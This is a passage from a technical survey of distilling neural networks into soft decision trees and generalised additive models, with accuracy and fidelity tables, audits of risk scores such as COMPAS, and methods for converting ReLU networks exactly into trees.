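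α_i = Σ_x P^i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P^i(x),

and over all inner nodes it comes to

C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)],

where λ sets its strength. A node with an even split contributes 0.69λ, and one that sends 99% of its inputs the same way contributes 2.31λ.

An even split is a reasonable default near the root but less so near the leaves, where a node might receive 90 images of a 3 and 10 of an 8. An even split that kept the 8s together would put 40 of the 3s with them. Frosst and Hinton got better accuracy when they halved the penalty's strength at each level, making it proportional to 2^(−d) at depth d. *POETREE* (2022) adopted the same penalty, with a decay by depth, for its soft trees.

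α_i is hard to estimate at deep nodes because training processes the data in small batches. With 128 images in a batch and even splits, a node seven levels down gets the equivalent of one image, so its α_i is mostly noise. Frosst and Hinton replaced it with a running average over past batches, using a longer window for deeper nodes. They report that this, combined with the decaying penalty, gave much better test accuracy.

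Training can still fail. In the notes to *Soft Decision Tree*, a widely available PyTorch version, xuyxu warns that the loss may suddenly become NaN (not a number), attributes this to the nearly flat ends of the sigmoid curve, and recommends a smaller learning rate.

### How much the teacher helps

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on three datasets: MNIST, positions from the game Connect4 labelled with the final result, and Letter, which describes images of capital letters with 16 numerical measurements. For MNIST, the teacher was a network with two convolutional layers, and the soft targets combined its predictions with the true labels. For Letter, the teacher was an ensemble of networks.

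| Dataset | Depth of tree | Tree without teacher | Tree with teacher | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% | 49% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported | unknown |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% | 17% |

On MNIST, distillation closed about half the accuracy gap between the tree and the network, but the tree still makes 324 errors per 10,000 images, compared with the network's 79. On Letter, distillation closed only a sixth of the gap, and the tree misclassifies nearly one letter in five, compared with about one in 25 for the ensemble.

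xuyxu's experiments gave a similar result for trees trained without a teacher. Trained on the MNIST labels, the trees reached at best 94.15% accuracy at depth 5 and 94.38% at depth 7. A tree of depth 5 has 31 filters and one of depth 8 has 255, so eight times as many filters add about 0.3 percentage points. Frosst and Hinton's explanation is that soft trees overfit at a smaller size than networks do because too little data reaches the lower nodes.

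### Reading the filters

Frosst and Hinton wanted a model whose decisions are easy to explain, and wrote that a reader can simply examine the filters on the path. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the eight filters on a path contain 6,272 weights. Explaining the averaged output would require all 255 filters, or about 200,000 weights. Craven's promoter trees contained 105 feature values in total and already looked hard to follow. A path on the Letter dataset has only 144 weights (nine filters of 16), but the tree also falls furthest short of its teacher on that dataset.

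Frosst and Hinton reasonably reply that nobody needs to read the weights as numbers. A filter for images has one weight per pixel, so people can look at it as an image. They show a tree of depth 4 for MNIST in which one node near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter picks out the two places where extra strokes would join the ends of a 3 and turn it into an 8. Together, the filter and the constant b_i describe a slanted test completely. This is an advantage over methods that search for one input that strongly activates a hidden unit, since many other inputs might activate the unit just as much.

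On Connect4, the root's filter separates games with pieces along the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton concluded that these two types of game develop differently enough that it was useful to separate them first. Someone who didn't know this could learn it from the tree.

Both examples are convincing, but there are only two, and they are probably among the easier filters to describe. The 3-against-8 node only has to separate two digits, whereas a node near the top of an MNIST tree has to divide all ten into two groups, and there may be no short description of what the digits in one group have in common. The tree in the picture has depth 4, while the 96.76% accuracy came from a tree with 16 times as many leaves. Filters for the Letter dataset can't be viewed as pictures, because its features are measurements with no spatial layout. Frosst and Hinton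 say they concentrated on spatial data for the sake of visualisation.

Frosst and Hinton also didn't test whether the explanations work. They didn't ask readers to predict or correct the tree's decisions. Whether a person could carry out its sums by hand (*simulatability*) is a separate question. They didn't measure fidelity either, which is defensible for a tree meant to replace the network, though the accuracies alone imply that it agrees with its MNIST teacher between about 96.0% and 97.6% of the time. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion about soft trees in general, finding that soft, slanted tests typically make a tree much harder to interpret, especially at the level of the single test.

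Some later work tries to reduce how much people have to read. *Soft Decision Tree classifier* (Shamir, 2025) builds on Frosst and Hinton's design and displays only the largest weights at each node. This is convenient but can mislead, because a feature with weight 0.5 will top the list even if a hundred features with weights of −0.02 together outweigh it. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* uses a regulariser that aims to concentrate each test on fewer features during training. This is safer because the remaining weights are then negligible.

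Shamir's results also leave it unclear whether a soft tree is worth using over a simpler model. On seven clinical datasets, soft trees of depth 3 trained without a teacher had an average AUC of 0.87, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An ordinary decision tree of the same depth had 0.83, so the soft tests helped. But logistic regression had 0.88, even though it puts a single weighted sum through a sigmoid curve and so has in effect one filter, while the tree has seven. The soft trees did better than logistic regression in most of Shamir's simulations, so which model is better depends on the data.

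Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured the fidelity of soft trees that explain a network near a single input. They replaced LIME's linear model with a soft tree, which they made by growing an ordinary tree on altered copies of the input, softening its tests, and then tuning it by gradient descent to match the network's outputs. They measured fidelity as the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the tree reproduces. The soft tree had higher fidelity than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets, with an increase from 0.89 to 0.96 on California house prices and from 0.44 to 0.58 on handwritten digits. On the digits, however, the soft tree's explanations varied more when they repeated the procedure on fresh samples, with an average similarity of 0.82 against 0.96 for the ordinary tree.

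### Freezing a soft tree into a hard one

If gradual tests are mainly useful for training, one can remove them afterwards and keep an ordinary tree. Researchers call this *hardening* or *freezing*, and they do it in two ways that can give different answers. Zeng, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees*, send each input to its most likely leaf, as Frosst and Hinton do. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, replace each sigmoid with a yes-or-no test at the same boundary. For the applicant in the table above, the first method gives "left, left" and a refusal. The second follows the more likely branch at each node, so it gives "right, right" and a loan. Only the second method produces a tree in which the tests on the path fully determine the answer.

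Moayyedi and Yang measured how much freezing worsens performance on an artificial problem with two features and four classes, using trees with 63 slanted tests. They describe steepness by a temperature that divides each node's score, so it is the inverse of β. This temperature is unrelated to the one that softens a teacher's outputs.

| Temperature during training | Soft tree accuracy | Frozen tree accuracy |
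|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

With the temperature fixed at 1, the soft tree did well partly by blending its leaves' predictions, and freezing it lowered accuracy by seven points. With the temperature fixed at 0.01, the tests were nearly hard from the start, so freezing changed little, but the tree trained badly. Lowering the temperature gradually from 1 to 0.01 solved both problems, and the accuracy of the soft and frozen trees then differed by the equivalent of one test example in 2,000.

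They also made the frozen tree smaller. A penalty on the size of the weights during training (an *L1 penalty*) drives many of them towards zero, and a node whose weights are all close to zero can be removed because it always sends inputs the same way. Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. A second routine uses linear programming to find branches that no input can reach because the tests above them contradict one another, and a third merges neighbouring leaves that give the same class. The search for contradictions removed a substantial number of nodes here, but it would probably remove far fewer for MNIST. Slanted tests soon contradict one another in two dimensions, whereas eight tests on 784 pixels are much easier to satisfy together.

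Zeng and colleagues write that freezing a soft tree into a hard one works well in classification but often leaves a gap between the two in regression, where the tree predicts a number. They trained a soft tree with two levels of tests to reproduce a function with four flat steps, which a hard tree of that size can represent exactly. During training the soft tree's loss mostly fell, while the loss of the corresponding hard tree first rose and then dropped sharply, so improving the soft tree can make the frozen one worse. Raising β to 3 or 5 narrowed the gap but made training harder, and Frosst and Hinton's balance penalty didn't close it either. In another test, soft trees trained on different samples looked alike, but their frozen versions varied a lot, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret the frozen tree's tests.

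Freezing a soft tree can also reduce its accuracy in classification. Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, froze *adaptive neural trees*, a kind of soft tree with small networks at its nodes. Accuracy on MNIST stayed at 98.14%, but on SensIT, a dataset of sensor readings, it fell from 84.20% to 76.36%. The standard deviation over ten runs on SensIT rose from 0.27 to 10.32 points, which suggests that a few runs failed badly while others lost little.

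### Training a hard tree directly

One way to avoid the loss from freezing is to use hard tests throughout, but hard tests provide no gradient for training. A common workaround, the *straight-through estimator*, uses the hard test to compute the prediction but treats the test as smooth when computing the update. The update is therefore computed for a slightly different tree from the one that makes the predictions. Mao et al. (2025), in *Differentiable Decision Tree via “ReLU+Argmin” Reformulation*, consider this workaround suboptimal and also object that soft trees only approximate hard decisions.

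Panda and colleagues found an exact alternative for classification. Their method scores each leaf by adding up the absolute values of all the nodes' scores, then subtracting the absolute value at each node on the leaf's path where the input would take the other branch. In the bank's tree, the applicant scores 0.4 at the root, 0.4 at the right child and −2.9 at the left child, so the absolute values add up to 3.7. The leaf "right, right" keeps all 3.7. "Left, left" loses the root's 0.4 and "right, left" loses the right child's 0.4, so both score 3.3. "Left, right" loses the root's 0.4 and the left child's 2.9, so it scores 0.4.

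The leaf that a hard tree would choose always has the highest score because it is the only leaf with nothing subtracted from its score. The scores change smoothly with the weights except at the borders, so ordinary gradient descent can train the tree. The trained tree needs no separate freezing step.

Panda and colleagues trained such trees on the labels alone, with no teacher, and their datasets include all three of Frosst and Hinton's. The trees reached 96.16% on MNIST, 82.03% on Connect4 and 89.19% on Letter, compared with 94.00%, 79.52% and 86.13% for the straight-through method they tested against. Their tree is slightly less accurate than Frosst and Hinton's distilled tree on MNIST, but 1.4 points more accurate on Connect4 and eight points more accurate on Letter.

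The comparison isn't exact, because the Letter tree is one level deeper and the training sets may differ, but eight points is a large difference. Slanted trees of nearly the same size can classify letters much better than Frosst and Hinton's did, so their tree was limited by its training as well as its form. Their teacher gave it only part of the improvement that better training can achieve without a teacher.

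## Distilling into generalised additive models

If a network's approval score falls gradually as debt rises, a decision tree can only copy the decline in steps, and each step requires another leaf. A generalised additive model can copy it as one curve. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed using additive models as students and compared them with other ways of summarising a network in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*.

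### Fitting the curves

The additive student has the form

F̂(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_p(x_p),

where h₀ is a constant and each h_i is the feature shape of one of the p features. Training chooses the constant and the shapes to minimise the average squared difference from the teacher over the T training examples:

loss = (1/T) Σ_t [F(x^t) − F̂(x^t)]².

In regression, F is the teacher's predicted value. In classification, F is the teacher's logit, which suits a sum better than a probability does because it has no upper or lower limit.

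Tan and colleagues built the shapes in two ways. One uses *splines*, smooth curves joined from cubic pieces. The other uses *cyclic gradient boosting*, which adds very small trees to the student one at a time. Each tree uses a single feature, such as income or debt, to predict part of the student's remaining error, and the algorithm cycles through all the features many times. The income trees add up to a single step-shaped curve. Boosted trees follow sudden jumps better than splines but look more jagged where there are few examples. The two methods performed about equally well on real data.

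In this method, the teacher only has to label its own training set, whereas TREPAN needs made-up inputs. The student therefore never learns from applicants who couldn't exist.

### Reading a feature shape

In the bank's additive model from the first section, the debt curve has a height of −0.4 at a debt of 2. If its height at a debt of 3 is −1.4, then raising the debt from 2 to 3 lowers the logit by 1 and multiplies the odds of repayment by e^(−1), or about 0.37, for every applicant. Only differences in height along a curve are meaningful, because adding 5 to the whole debt curve and subtracting 5 from h₀ changes no prediction.

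A student's curves could reflect the data more than the network. To check, Tan and colleagues invented a function of eight features with no interactions between them, added two irrelevant features, and trained networks on 50,000 examples. They scored each model by its root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of its errors. An additive model trained directly on the data had an RMSE of 0.02, so an additive model can express the function almost perfectly. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units had an RMSE of 0.14, and its student had 0.12. A network with only eight hidden units had 0.46, as did its student. The students' curves missed details that the directly trained model captured, and the small network's student missed more of them, so these faults must come from the networks.

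*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, contains a similar test on medical data. Doctors often sort a measurement into ranges, such as normal, mild fever and high fever for temperature. Tan and colleagues trained a teacher network to predict pneumonia risk from measurements sorted into ranges, then trained a student on the original, unsorted measurements and the teacher's outputs. The student's curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate jumped at the doctors' cut-points. The student was not given those cut-points, so it can only have learned them from the teacher.

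Curves like these can also reveal faults that researchers did not introduce deliberately. A 2018 challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO encouraged participants to make the prediction move in only one direction as each of 16 features increased. The student's curves for a network trained on the challenge data met this expectation for 15 features. The curve for the number of months since the applicant last opened an account rose when it should have fallen. Tan and colleagues then varied that feature in the network's inputs and found that the network's prediction rose with it for 70% of applicants.

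### Fidelity and accuracy on five datasets

Three other methods can also produce one curve per feature. *Partial dependence* sets every applicant's debt to the same value, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for each value of debt. *Shapley values* divide each prediction among the features according to a rule from game theory. A third method multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the network's output with respect to that feature. The last two explain single predictions, so Tan and colleagues averaged their results at each value of a feature to get a curve.

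They compared these methods with the boosted-tree student on five datasets, using the larger network as the teacher. This table gives the RMSE between each summary and the network's scores or logits, so lower numbers mean higher fidelity.

| Dataset | Additive student | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
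| Loan scores | 1.74 | 3.85 | 4.83 | 5.93 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 1.78 | 3.17 | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| FICO credit data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The student had the lowest error on every dataset, as expected, because training minimises this error. The size of its lead is more informative. On loan scores its error was less than half that of the next best method, but on bike rentals it was only slightly lower.

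The next table gives accuracy on the true labels, as RMSE for the first two datasets (lower is better) and as AUC for the others (higher is better).

| Dataset | Network | Additive student | Partial dependence | Averaged Shapley values | Averaged gradients | Student with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.38 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| Loan scores | 1.91 | 2.35 | 4.31 | 5.10 | 6.04 | 2.13 |
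| Magic | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.890 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.822 |
| FICO credit data | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.794 |

On pneumonia and FICO, the student predicts as well as the network. On bike rentals, its error is more than twice the network's, and its predictions differ from the network's (RMSE 0.92) by far more than the network's differ from the truth (0.38), so its curves don't fully describe that network. Shapley values show that the loss comes from giving each feature a single curve. Averaging them into such curves raised their RMSE on bike rentals from 0.37, about the same as the network's, to 1.02, because the effect of a feature on bike rentals depends on the other features.

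### What is lost without interactions

Suppose a network computes x₁ × x₂, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. When x₁ is +1, the output is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the best height for the x₁ curve at that point is zero. The same is true when x₁ is −1, and for both values of x₂. The best additive student therefore predicts zero for every input. A reader would conclude from its flat curves that neither feature matters, although changing either one always flips the network's output.

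An additive student can capture part of most interactions. In the bank's toy network, the effect of debt depends on income. If the four combinations in this table are equally common, then when debt rises from 2 to 3, the best additive student subtracts two points at either income.

| Income | Debt | Network's score | Student's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
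| 2 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

The curves already account for the average effect of debt. The remainder in the last column has the same pattern as x₁ × x₂, and no choice of curves can reduce it.

Tan and colleagues saw both outcomes when they added interactions to their invented function. Adding x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, left the student's curves for x₁ and x₂ unchanged. Adding |x₃|^(2|x₄|), which averages 1/(2|x₄| + 1) over x₃, gave the student's curve for x₄ a peak in the middle. A reader can't tell from that peak whether x₄ has this effect on its own or only on average over x₃.

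Adding pairwise terms h_ij(x_i, x_j) can recover much of the lost accuracy, and people can view each term as a heat map or a set of curves. On bike rentals, these terms reduced the student's RMSE from 0.98 to 0.60. One term combined the time of day with whether it was a working day, because demand peaks from 7 to 9 am and 5 to 7 pm on working days but between 10 am and 4 pm at weekends. Without that term, the student has to use the same time-of-day curve for both. A decision tree also reached 0.60, but a tree with 64 leaves had an RMSE of about 1.0, so the better tree must have been much larger.

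Pairs aren't always enough. The time of day and the type of day also interact with temperature, which would take a three-way term to capture. There are also many pairs to choose from. The 12 features of the bike data form 66 pairs, and the 46 features of the pneumonia data form 1,035. On Magic, adding pairs did not change the AUC, which is odd because a decision tree did better there (0.914) and its advantage probably came from interactions.

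### When main effects and interactions trade places

Pairwise terms make the single-feature curves ambiguous. Take two models of features that are each +1 or −1:

- Model A has the curve 2x₁ and the interaction x₁x₂.
- Model B has the curve −x₁ and the interaction x₁x₂ + 3x₁.

Models A and B both add up to 2x₁ + x₁x₂, so they make identical predictions. But the x₁ curve rises in model A and falls in model B, so a bank that published only the curves could choose whether x₁ appears to raise or lower the prediction.

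*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) resolves this by allowing an interaction to contain only what no smaller set of features can represent. If x₂ is evenly split, the interaction in model B averages 3 when x₁ is +1 and −3 when x₁ is −1. That average depends on x₁ alone, so it belongs in the x₁ curve. Moving it there changes the curve from −x₁ to 2x₁, which turns model B into model A. The paper gives a fast algorithm that does this exactly for models made of trees. When the algorithm was applied to additive models trained on several datasets, some effects changed so much that they contradicted the earlier ones.

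Feature shapes, like fidelity, still depend on the population of inputs. If x₂ is +1 for 90% of people, its average is 0.8, so x₁x₂ contributes 0.8x₁ to the x₁ curve. The network still computes x₁x₂, but the student's curve for x₁, which was flat in the first population, is now steep, while its curve for x₂ is still flat.

### Correlated features

Even without interactions, the curves are ambiguous when features are correlated. If two features are always equal, moving any part of one feature's curve to the other's leaves every prediction unchanged. In the bike data, temperature and "feeling" temperature come close to this, with a correlation of 0.988.

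Tan and colleagues doubled the number of rentals in the training data wherever the actual temperature was between 15 and 18, then trained a new network and a new student. A bump appeared in the student's curve for actual temperature, as it should have, but also in its curve for feels-like temperature. When they instead raised rentals wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, the bump appeared in the curve for humidity, which has no close substitute in the data.

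They concluded that additive explanations spread an effect across correlated features. But the network may have done some of the spreading itself, since it could have learned the change from either temperature, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two causes. People should therefore read the curves of strongly correlated features together, which gets harder as the number of such features grows.

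### Asthma and pneumonia

*Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) describes the best-known case for reading a model before using it, a pneumonia study from the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were at high risk, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method. But the researchers decided the networks weren't safe to use on patients, because another method, which learned readable rules, had produced a rule that predicted lower risk for patients with asthma.

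The pattern in the data was real. People with asthma tend to see a doctor sooner, and hospitals treated them aggressively when they had pneumonia, often in intensive care. Caruana explains that this treatment brought their risk of death below that of other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have withdrawn the care that was protecting them. The diabetes model that Bastani and colleagues examined with a tree had probably picked up a similar pattern.

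In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to pneumonia risk in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using additive models trained on patient records. The models showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, patterns the 1990s rules had missed. An AAAS talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, states the belief that the old network had learned these patterns too. Distilling that network into an additive model would have been one way to check this.

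Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers even with this pattern, because they need to know what happens to patients under the usual care, but says that it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The repair is easy in an additive model because a doctor can change the asthma term directly. If the model is a student that only explains a network, however, editing it doesn't change the network.

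### Auditing a risk score

A student model can show that a score assigns more risk to some group, but not whether the outcomes justify it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) therefore trains two additive models on the same people. The *mimic model* is trained to predict the risk score, and the *outcome model* to predict what really happened. Subtracting the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's shows where the score assigns more or less risk than the outcomes suggest. Two decision trees can't be lined up in this way. The method needs only a table of features, scores and outcomes, so it works even if the owner of the score refuses to answer queries.

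The rules behind two of the scores were partly known. One score, for finding weapons in police stops in New York, gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave zero to everything else. The other was a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the 16 features in their data, and the mimic model's curves for the other eight, including race and sex, were flat.

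Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, using data obtained by the news organisation ProPublica. Prior offences had a similar effect in both models, but the mimic model assigned low risk to 18- and 19-year-olds, while the outcome model assigned them about the highest. The mimic model also assigned more risk to African Americans, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes supported. Tan and colleagues add that past discrimination may also have biased the outcomes.

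These findings are less secure than the first two because the mimic model copies COMPAS poorly. Its RMSE was about 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores were spread evenly, predicting the average score for everyone would give an RMSE of 2.9. A random forest did no better, and adding data on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so neither the additive form nor a shortage of data seems to be the main problem.

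The likelier cause is that ProPublica's data lack a feature that COMPAS uses. Tan and colleagues tested for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should tend to make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. The gap in the race curves could then partly come from a missing feature that is correlated with race and weighted too heavily by COMPAS. That might still be unfair, but it would be a different problem from using race itself.

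The fourth score, from the lender Lending Club, shows what an interaction can add. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. This effect was much smaller in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its score too slowly to keep up.

They deliberately included race and sex in both models, even where the original score might not use them. Removing race from a model's inputs doesn't remove bias from the labels, and the model can still learn that bias through correlated features such as income. Leaving race out of the audit makes the bias harder to see.

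### Additive models without a teacher

The outcome model has no teacher, like most additive models in use today. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main modern types. *Explainable boosting machines* build their curves from trees by cyclic gradient boosting, like the boosted-tree student, but fit them to the true labels. *Neural additive models* use a separate neural network for each feature and add up the outputs. Each network has only one input, so a single curve shows its whole behaviour.

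Distillation can still be useful when the teacher is already additive. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, trained one small network per feature to rank search results, then replaced each network with a curve of five straight segments. The teacher had no interactions between features, so distillation could not lose any. On Yahoo search data, the quality of the top ten results stayed at 75.33% of a perfect ranking. On a Microsoft dataset, it fell from 45.09% to 44.15%, and the quality of the single top result fell more, from 44.31% to 41.63%. The distilled models ran about 20 times faster.

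### Taking only the interactions from the teacher

Fitting an explainable boosting machine requires choosing which interactions to include. The standard method, FAST, is a quick greedy search that considers only pairs. Jia and colleagues instead select interactions using a *tabular foundation model*, a large network trained in advance on many tables. They mainly use TabPFN-2, which was trained on artificial tables and can make predictions for new rows of an unfamiliar table, given example rows from it, without further training.

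TabDistill first gives TabPFN-2 the dataset. For each row, it then hides different combinations of features, records how the prediction changes, and works out which groups of two or three features have a joint effect. It counts how often each group appears across all the rows and passes the most frequent ones to an explainable boosting machine as the interactions it may use. The boosting machine learns the shapes of these interactions and its single-feature curves from the true labels rather than from TabPFN-2's predictions.

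Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions by the accuracy of the resulting model.

| Average rank | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, one interaction | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
| Regression, eight interactions | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| Regression, all numbers of interactions | 3.52 | 4.64 | 5.16 |
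| Classification, all numbers of interactions | 3.05 | 3.81 | 4.31 |

RuleFit finds interactions by extracting rules from a random forest. TabDistill helped most when the model could have only a few interactions, which is also when the model is easiest to read. With five or six interactions, though, FAST had a slightly higher AUC.

Ranks don't show how much accuracy improved, and these probably exaggerate the difference. Seven of the nine methods were versions of TabDistill. With one interaction, all seven had average ranks below 2 in regression, so they must often have tied, presumably because they chose the same interaction. Whenever FAST did even slightly worse than all of them, it ranked eighth at best.

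In data on used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found a three-way interaction between longitude, latitude and model type, because prices varied by location differently for sport and non-sport models. RuleFit missed this interaction, and FAST could not have found it. The resulting model had the lowest error of the three, but a reader needs two maps to understand the interaction term.

Across a collection of regression datasets, the explainable boosting machine with four of these interactions had an average rank of 2.26 among six models. That was better than XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of boosted trees, at 3.30, but worse than TabPFN itself, at 1.63. Jia and colleagues warn that TabDistill can pass on the foundation model's mistakes, including interactions that aren't real. The boosting machine can shrink a useless term when it learns from the labels, but it can't add an interaction that the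 foundation model missed.

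## When a network can be written as a small tree

Better training can improve a tree, as it did on the Letter dataset. But some networks compute functions that no small tree can closely approximate, however it is trained. Whether a small tree is enough depends on the function and on the kind of test the tree may use.

### A diagonal boundary and a parity check

Suppose a network outputs "yes" whenever x₁ is greater than x₂, and both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its boundary is the diagonal of a square. A tree that compares one feature at a time with a threshold can only split the square along horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. With k equal steps, the tree misclassifies two triangles per step, each with an area of 1/(8k²), for a total error of 1/(4k). Agreeing with the network on 99% of the square therefore takes 25 steps with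 two leaves each, or 50 leaves, and 99.9% agreement takes 500 leaves. A tree that can test whether x₁ − x₂ is above zero matches the network exactly with one test.

The tree needs more leaves when the comparison involves more features. If the network compares x₃ with the average of x₁ and x₂, the same construction needs a 17-by-17 grid of columns and 578 leaves for 99% agreement. Each path in the 50-leaf tree has only about six tests, so a person could easily follow any path and still not notice that the network just compares two numbers.

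Parity is a more extreme case. The input is d yes-or-no features, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number of them are true. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so a leaf that has tested fewer than d features is right for exactly half of the possible inputs that reach it. An exact tree therefore needs 2^d leaves, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for 20. Accepting a few errors hardly helps. If all inputs are equally common, 99% agreement on ten features still takes more than 1,000 leaves. (The additive student with flat curves was copying the two-feature case.)

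Yet a network needs only ten hidden units for the parity of ten features. If s is the number of true features, the sum

s − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3) + …

is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. A tree that may test s itself (above 0.5, above 1.5, and so on) needs just 11 leaves. So neither function is complicated. Both are only awkward for trees that test one feature at a time.

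### Exact conversion

A tree with slanted tests can reproduce many networks exactly. The bank's toy network has the hidden units A = max(0, income − 2 × debt) and B = max(0, debt − 1), and its score is 2A − B. These units are called *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs zero when it is off and a weighted sum of its inputs when it is on. The *activation pattern* is the list of which units are on, and for each pattern the network reduces to one linear formula.

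| Is income above 2 × debt? | Is debt above 1? | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 × income − 5 × debt + 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 × income − 4 × debt |
| No | Yes | 1 − debt |
| No | No | 0 |

This is a decision tree with two levels of tests and a formula at each leaf. It gives the applicant with income 5 and debt 2 a score of 1, as the network does. If the bank lends whenever the score is positive, only the first leaf needs another test, which checks whether income is above 2.5 × debt − 0.5. In a deeper network, the on-off states of the first layer turn each unit in the second layer into a linear formula of the original inputs. The tree can then test those units and continue layer by layer.

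In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) described how to convert any network with piecewise linear units into an equivalent decision tree, and concluded that neural networks are interpretable by design and that the black-box view of them is obsolete. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proved the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks.

An exact tree can explain a toy network, but not a large one. A path through the tree can have one test for every hidden unit, and each test can weigh every feature. With 1,000 hidden units, the explanation of one decision is a list of up to 1,000 weighted sums, which is roughly the network's own calculation in a different order. The whole tree is far larger, since a first layer of just 64 units allows up to 2^64 patterns of active and inactive units, or about 18 quintillion. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives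 of ReLU Networks*, used this exponential growth to represent large trees compactly, training networks in which M units stand for a slanted tree with 2^M leaves. The network is compact because the tree's branches share weights, and writing out the tree loses that saving.

Many on-off patterns never occur, because their conditions contradict one another. For a small network that computes x², Aytekin could prune the tree from 16 leaves to five. The saving is greatest when there are few inputs. In a network with two inputs and one layer of 32 hidden units, each unit divides the plane along a line. The 32 lines create at most 529 regions, so at most 529 of the more than four billion on-off patterns can occur. With ten inputs and 100 hidden units, the maximum is about 19 trillion regions.

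*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that creates only the branches some input can reach. At each node, it uses linear programming to check whether the inputs that arrive there could switch the next unit on, and whether they could leave it off. It adds a test only if both are possible. The tree's size is at most polynomial in layer width, but the exponent grows with the number of input variables times the number of layers.

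They tested the conversion on networks for two standard control problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs). Every conversion took less than a minute. With the tree in place of the network, a solver was up to 21 times faster at checking whether the car always reaches the top in time, and up to twice as fast at checking whether the pole stays up. An exact conversion is valuable even if nobody reads the tree, because a proof about the tree is also a proof about the network.

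Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, shrink the tree further by building only the branches that at least one training example reaches. A training set of 1,000 examples therefore produces at most 1,000 activation patterns, however large the network. On three small datasets, conversion time grew roughly with the number of hidden units to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory. The tree is exact for the patterns in the training data, but a new input may have a different pattern and need a new branch.

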